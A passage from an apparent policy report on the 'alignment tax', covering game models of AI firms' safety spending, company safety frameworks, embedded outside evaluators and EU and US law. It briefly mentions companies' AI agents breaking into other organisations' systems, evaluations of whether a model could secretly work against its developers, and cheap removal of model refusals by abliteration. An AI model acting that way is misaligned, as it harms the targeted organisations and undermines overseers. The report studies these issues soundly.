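The models differ on who suffers when a firm skips safety work. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the players who ignore safety.

In the two-firm game, whether a firm should pay the tax depends on which firms the harm hits. If a harm of 6 hits both firms, each should pay only if it expects the other to. If the harm hits only firms that skip the tax, a firm earns 5 by paying and 4 by skipping even if its rival skips, so it should pay whatever its rival does.

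Real cases match neither extreme. A company whose agent deletes customers' files will probably lose those customers, some of them to rivals. A fraud victim's loss may cost the developer nothing. A catastrophe might hurt everyone, including the developer, but Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it can pay.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion can spend $300 million on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. For society, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $10 billion. The firm can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about profit, it will skip the safeguard.

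### Would customers or staff punish it?

Customers could make skipping the tax unprofitable by leaving careless firms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which firms share a market in proportion to their speed. A firm that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

Suppose two firms split a market worth 20 equally, and safety costs each firm 2. If both pay for safety, each earns 8. A firm that skips safety and works 50% faster than its rival gets 60% of the market, or 12, but earns nothing if it is found out. Ignoring the risk of disaster, skipping pays only if the chance of being found out is below one third.

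Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect that chance to be low. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Customers may learn about a weakness only after an accident, which is too late if the harm can't be undone. Even those who find out have little reason to leave over a missing safeguard that would have protected only strangers.

Employees are better informed, and many of them care about how their work affects other people. They can object or leave, and a company short of skilled researchers has reason to listen. But resignations can remove the people most likely to object next time. Tan recalls that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems, in May 2024 after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned.

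Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make careless firms in established industries bear more of the harm they cause. In 2019, they considered these pressures weaker in AI.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make firms more likely to develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same. The right-hand column applies them to the two-firm table near the start of this section.

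| Condition | Meaning | In the two-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to pay | Not enough on its own, since skipping pays either way |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both pay | Each earns 8 |
| Low exposure | A firm that pays alone loses little | Not met: it earns 1 instead of 6 |
| Low advantage | A firm that skips alone gains little | Nearly met: it earns 9 instead of 8 |
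| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both skip | Each earns 6 instead of 8 |

Cooperation here means that firms keep up an acceptable level of safety work. They would still compete on price and quality, unlike a cartel that agrees to raise prices. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, collaborate on research problems, open more of their work to outside oversight, and support stronger incentives to meet safety standards.

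Joint research could change the firms' incentives by reducing the tax. If it cut the cost of the safeguard in the example from 2 to 0.5, two firms that both paid would earn 9.5 each, while a lone skipper would still earn 9, so skipping alone would no longer be more profitable. But a firm that paid alone would earn only 2.5, so each would have to be about 88% sure that the other would pay before paying too. Outside oversight could help provide that assurance.

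## Have companies kept paying voluntarily?

Leading AI companies have mostly kept paying for safeguards they can already afford, but they have become less willing to promise more expensive ones unless their rivals pay for them too. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though they offered very different amounts of access.

### Did other companies follow Anthropic's example?

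Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights.

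Anthropic hoped its competitors would copy the policy and start a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) claimed some success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months and that some companies later introduced classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons.

The order of events is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example led other companies to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had tried it. The later companies may therefore have been following METR as much as Anthropic. METR counted twelve developers with published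 policies.

A company can publish a framework for little more than the cost of writing it. The classifiers are better evidence of voluntary spending, because they add to running costs and companies could drop them. But Anthropic didn't name the companies that had copied the classifiers. New frameworks are also weaker evidence of voluntary adoption than they used to be, because California, among others, now requires large developers to publish one.

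### The first time the policy became expensive

Anthropic's policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when the company was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, including the classifiers, and later said it had done this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

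But Anthropic did not keep every promise it had made about reaching ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next safeguards would be ready before anyone needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did specify which abilities would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included tests for early warning signs.

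Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard that month. From 14 May, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights. The company reasoned that someone planning a biological attack would more likely use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that very few employees could steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic was both setting the standard and trying to meet it.

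### The pledge to pause becomes conditional

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

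Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore changed the pledge before being forced into a long pause, so the change shows that the company expected to be unable to sustain such a pause, not that it had refused one.

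People disagreed about how much had changed. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* denied that the old pledge had always depended on what other companies did, arguing that Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy. Anthropic's own account supports the commenter, describing the previous version as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

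Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally". The table gives simplified versions of three of the policy's four thresholds.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams get no significant help |
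| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend the same protections to more kinds of request | The same argument for well-resourced groups, with much stronger security for the weights |
| Double the pace of AI progress | Research on security, records of all critical development work, and published risk reports | A strong argument that even a leading state could not misuse or steal the model |

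In the first row, the two columns are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own. It already runs those classifiers at a modest cost. The columns differ more for safeguards that are more expensive and whose cost is harder to predict. A single company may be unable to provide some of these alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, according to which the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

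The policy still contains two promises to delay development, both for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will hold back until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

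Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the kind of race where the temptation to skip the tax is greatest. Suppose three companies are about to build such a model and only two of them have excellent safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no significant lead and not all its competitors are careful. It also warns that, even in the two cases the promises cover, it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

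Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company can still choose to bear the alignment tax, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule requiring it to. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic replaced part of the old pledge with public reporting. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. By April it had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on its data retention. The security goal only required starting the projects, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals.

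### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about careless rivals

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

1. It will first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
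2. It will publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It will check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It will still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The second condition is valuable because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. The last two may restrain OpenAI less than they seem to. Suppose developers A, B and C block 95%, 90% and 50% of dangerous requests, and C's model is as capable as the others. A and B could drop to 60% and 55% and still be more protective than C. Each could also argue that it had added little to the overall risk, because anyone with a dangerous request could already take it to C.

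Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework. It wrote that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers use them, and that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This wording would let Google DeepMind decline to adopt its protocols simply because others had not adopted similar ones, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Google DeepMind has since updated the framework twice, most recently in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers that update an improvement overall but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

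The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for safeguards against misuse, because a careless rival can undermine them just as an open-weight model can, but it is poor for measures that keep a company's own agents under control. None of the clauses quoted here distinguishes between the two.

### What they did when safety became costly in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did more than their public policies required. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause that February, but it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

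However, both companies' agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems. A company in that position has good commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem, because it risks lawsuits and frightened customers. The pauses show that these companies will stop work after an embarrassing accident. They are weaker evidence that a company would pause to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet, or one that would fall on strangers who could never trace it to the company. The pauses also lasted only days or weeks, and nobody knows whether either company would accept a delay long enough to lose its market position.

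### Comparing safeguards between companies

Anthropic has published more than any other company about its classifiers against biological weapons, and its policy commits it to keeping them whatever its rivals do. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published model weights, so a classifier on their own servers would screen only part of their models' use.

Government tests of these open models allow only a partial comparison. AISI's hacking tests showed that DeepSeek's safeguards interfered little, but CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag measures the model's ability, not its safeguards. The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi comes from a successful attack by Mindgard, a private company. That is not enough to rank Kimi, because testers have also broken through the safeguards of closed models.

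Some companies let outsiders examine models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering, and much private information about how the developers use and monitor AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one. Each developer decided which of its private information the public report could disclose, so readers depended on both METR's honesty and the developers' willingness to share.

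The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest independent scorecard, covers nine companies. A panel of outside experts grades each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index twice a year. It hopes bad grades will hurt companies' reputations enough to offset some of the commercial pressure to neglect safety.

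eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition of the index with only a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) followed, both with a C. Three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek, with the French company Mistral in last place. OpenAI had the best marks for risk assessment, which the panel attributed to its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers.

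Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall accounts for one of the two places Meta gained. Despite Meta's higher rank, the index's reviewers named it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among the companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

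The index can't measure how much of the alignment tax each company bears. The panel works from public data and information the companies supply, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more about what it already does, and one that spends heavily but discloses little will score badly. eWeek also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The gap between 2.66 and 0.65 is probably large enough to reflect real differences in effort, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind could come from differences in what they disclose.

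### Trying to pay together

Companies that won't bear the alignment tax alone might bear it if their competitors do too. On 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed and suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

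The first proposal is the easiest to carry out because a company can do it alone. It could also make the second more realistic. A developer that agrees to slow down has to know whether its rivals are slowing down too, and evaluators inside each company could report this without revealing how anyone's models work.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI signed less than three months after its failing grade. The signatories promised, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a company that signs and does nothing risks only its reputation. Signing is therefore only a pledge, and each company has to be judged by what it did next.

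### What Anthropic has carried out

Anthropic announced its first partner within a week of the essay. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share, about $200 million a year, would be roughly 0.3% of its revenue, which was equivalent to about $67 billion a year in the third quarter. That is far less than it could lose by delaying a major model.

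Sharing information is probably the greater burden. Evaluators may need to see trade secrets to judge a model's risks, and what they publish could help competitors. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, as recounted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on.

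On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic has given up any right to veto their findings. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction.

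Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators. METR is at the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less independent of the industry than a non-profit like METR.

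### What OpenAI has carried out

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models for safety problems, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Apollo will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on finished models. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

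The terms for Apollo are public in some detail, which makes it possible to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves employees in advance and must be told before others have substantive conversations |
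| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain, and limits on using what employees say |

The limit on employees' statements could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a warning from its monitoring system. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing.

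Researchers quickly pointed out that Altman had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most how the company treats its evaluators.

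OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company had signalled in September that it wanted some control, when its principles for outside assessors included time for a company to fix problems before the findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw early helps attackers, but it also gives a company time to repair its reputation.

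Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators see. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The article notes that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily, but he agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

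Even the narrower programme is much larger than what came before. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or about 18 working days between them. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. If Apollo's team of six works full time for four months, it will have about 500 working days.

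Both programmes are too new to have proved much. A four-month assessment that began in mid-November would run until March 2027. The harder test will come when an evaluator finds something that would be expensive to fix or embarrassing to publish. It is also unclear what the accord's other four signatories have done to keep their promise, and there is no sign that companies have agreed on the pace of development.

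### Does Anthropic's growth show that safeguards are cheap?

Anthropic has some of the strictest safeguards in the industry, and its revenue has grown very quickly. The Indian Express' figures imply revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, the first full quarter in which Claude Fable 5's broad classifiers were running.

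Anthropic's rapid revenue growth is good evidence that strict safeguards don't have to ruin a company, but it doesn't show that they cost Anthropic nothing, because revenue might have grown faster without them. Mowshowitz puts growth in the third quarter at 45%, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second. That growth rate is compatible with the safeguards having either reduced revenue or increased it. If revenue would have grown by 50% without them, they cost the company about $580 million in three months. If it would have grown by only 40%, they added about the same amount.

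Several other things could explain the growth. Demand for coding agents rose across the industry, and most of Anthropic's customers rarely trigger its classifiers. Some businesses may also have chosen Anthropic because it seemed cautious, so its reputation for safety could have brought in revenue even if particular refusals drove customers away. Revenue growth may also have led to the safeguards, because a fast-growing company can more easily afford them.

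Comparing Anthropic with its competitors doesn't help much. OpenAI also pays for safeguards, and the two companies differ in model quality, prices and customers. The preference for OpenAI's models that Mowshowitz described could have hidden any effect of the safeguards, positive or negative.

A better test would compare similar customers of one company, some of whom encountered fewer safeguards than others. Anthropic created similar conditions in August 2026, when its retuned biology classifier reduced Fable 5's fallbacks far more on the consumer site than on the API. If fallbacks had been driving people away, consumer site use should then have risen among people who often asked about health or biology, relative to people who asked about other things. Anthropic has the records to check this but does not appear to have published such a comparison.

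Even that test would measure only the tax Anthropic pays now. The company called the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable but warned in the same announcement that this might not remain true at higher levels. A company can run cheap classifiers and still grow rapidly. Pausing for six months while competitors kept releasing models would be a different kind of expense, and no leading company has tried it.

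## Which laws reach those who avoid the tax?

Voluntary safeguards bind only the companies that adopt them, but a law can also bind other companies if it covers what they do. People and companies can avoid the tax by publishing a model's weights, by removing the safeguards from someone else's model, or by competing from abroad or while too small for the law to apply. The main laws in Europe and the United States reach large developers, including those that publish weights, but they hardly reach people who remove safeguards.

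### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must:

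- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. The expensive safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can put a smaller model in this category if it is as capable as the most advanced ones or has a similar impact.

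Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025), a provider can seek exemption from these duties by arguing that its model is less capable than its training suggests, but not by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk. Safeguards count only towards meeting the duties.

Developers who publish their weights can get a limited exemption. They don't have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, but it may restrict clearly dangerous uses.

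The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Suppose two developers publish their weights, one for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and the other for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. The first developer has to produce little more than two documents. The second has the same safety duties as a company that keeps its weights private, and must keep reducing the model's risks for as long as the model is in use. The second developer will struggle to do this because it can't monitor or repair the copies people have downloaded.

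The Act also applies to developers outside the EU, even if they give their models away. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the European market but a European company builds the model into its product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties, though it may know little about how the model was trained. This probably makes the law easier to enforce, since a regulator can fine a business in Paris more easily than a developer with no European office. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

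Keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the Act either. The Commission treats an internal model as on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects people's rights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't say when someone who changes another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission considers them the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a change that takes one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

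Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the threshold. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so for a given model, the threshold is equivalent to training on about one third of the original data. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use about 3.3 trillion to reach the threshold. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 300 million tokens, about one 11,000th as many.

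The gap in cost is also large. If the original training compute cost $100 million, the threshold is about $33 million. Restoring filtered knowledge to a 300-billion-parameter model might cost $5,000 to $8,000, based on the earlier extrapolation from protein models. Removing refusals can cost even less. A technique called abliteration changes the weights directly so that the model stops refusing, and WXXI News reports that a tool called Heretic can do this in as little as a few minutes.

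A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original training took uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take at most about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/2,500 of the higher threshold.

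The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model's risks in ways the original developer couldn't have foreseen. The threshold makes sense for modifications that add new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but it doesn't work for safeguard removal, which makes a model more dangerous by releasing abilities it already has.

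The Commission could still decide that a particular modifier is a provider. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and removing the refusals from a very capable model might well count as a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says its approach may change. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold as the point at which modifiers become providers, so people who remove safeguards have little reason to expect a fine.

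A much lower threshold would also cover a hospital or an insurer that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and sells the result. Yet it would miss someone who removes the refusals at home for private use, because only those who supply a model to others as part of a commercial activity count as providers. It wouldn't make hosting sites responsible either, since the Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the site. A rule about the effect of a change, such as a ban on distributing models altered to help with weapons, would fit the problem better than one about computing power, though it would still be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

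### American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to the largest developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

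Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from California's law. But a company that modifies a model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, a threshold even harder to reach than the EU's. A company with $400 million in revenue avoids the heaviest duties however dangerous its model is. The computing threshold is also ten times the EU's, so the developer of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations has safety duties in Europe but none under these two laws.

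A fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve the computing power needed each year. A competitor could build an equally capable model next year with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and fall outside both laws.

The fines are small for the companies the laws do cover. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A company of that size will probably comply to protect its reputation, or because it already does most of what the law requires.

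In late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security supports, demonstrated modified models to House lawmakers. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said it was frightening how readily available such software was. The briefing placed no legal duty on anyone who makes or shares these models.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

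A law also has to choose between the developer of a general-purpose model and the companies that adapt it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that the wrong choice can make products less safe than they would be with no rule. Their model has a developer, G, and a specialist, D, which adapts G's model for a field such as medicine:

1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both of them.
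2. G and D agree how to divide the revenue.
3. G builds the model and brings its safety to a level β₀.
4. D adapts the model and brings its safety to β₁, which can't be lower than β₀.

Either company can drop out, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is G's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ are the two companies' costs. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. The following table sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and divides the revenue equally.

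| Rule | Safety after G's work | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for D alone | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for G and 1 for D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a floor, G and D each add 0.25. If G added nothing, D would still add only 0.25 and the revenue would fall by half, so G has a good reason to contribute.

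A floor of 0.49 for D removes that reason. G can now do nothing, because D must bring the product to 0.49 by itself if G doesn't contribute. G loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. D does all the work but still earns slightly more than it would by dropping out. The product ends up at 0.49, which complies with the law but is less safe than before.

In this example, any floor for D between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. With a floor below 0.375, G would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save, so it carries on as before. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer, though G still shifts most of the cost to D.

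A high enough floor for G prevents this by limiting how much work G can leave to D. If G's floor were only 0.1 and D's were 0.49, G would stop at 0.1 and the product's final safety would still be 0.49. With a floor of 0.25, G would do as much as it did without any rule, and final safety would return to 0.5.

The higher floors in the last row of the table also raise both companies' profits. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little of it. They could promise each other to do more, but D would gain by breaking its promise once G had finished. A law that binds both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

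Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor for D reduces safety. The proof covers products that differ only in safety. In a simulation of 49,686 games in which the companies also invested in performance, weak floors aimed mainly at D reduced safety in some cases.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that regulators enforce the floor perfectly, and that D can only add to G's safety work. Because of that last assumption, it doesn't describe someone who removes an AI model's refusals. It applies better to ordinary businesses that build products on someone else's AI model. The EU has rules for both AI models and the products built on them, but developers of models without systemic risk mostly have to provide documentation. If a European rule set a weak safety standard for products built on such models, the models' developers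 might respond as G does.

Tsoy models a provider and its competing clients and finds no such effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simple quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

The timing of the bargaining may matter most. G and D divide the revenue before either does any safety work, so G keeps its full share even if it leaves all the work to D. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after it has invested. If it invested less, its clients would have to spend more to meet the floor, so they would gain less from the AI model and agree to pay less for it. Both arrangements probably exist, since some companies sign long agreements while others can renegotiate or switch when a new AI model comes out. No one has tested either economic model against data from AI companies, but a lawmaker can avoid the risk by never setting a floor below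 what companies already do.

### Other instruments, and who pays for them

Governments can also encourage safeguards without prescribing them. The options differ in who pays first and in who can escape them.

| Instrument | Who pays first | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | People nobody can trace, and firms with few assets |
| Compulsory insurance | The insured firm, through its premiums | Anyone who operates without a policy |
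| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers | Developers that pay no tax in the country |
| Tax credit for buyers of safe AI | Taxpayers | People who use free models |
| Government purchasing | Taxpayers | Firms that don't sell to the government |

Liability works best when a victim can identify a company that has money. Suppose someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads it anonymously, and a fraudster then uses it to steal from a pensioner. The fraudster and the modifier may be impossible to find. The original developer is easy to find, but it can argue that others broke its safeguards. If courts held the developer responsible, it would pay for harm it can't monitor or stop, and it might not publish its next model. That would also hurt people who use open models for legitimate work.

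Insurance could turn the risk of future harm into a regular bill. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, an insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to cover the expected loss. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.1% lowers the expected loss to $2 million and could save the firm up to $18 million a year in premiums. Insurance would also help the victims of a firm worth only $1 billion, which couldn't pay for all the damage itself.

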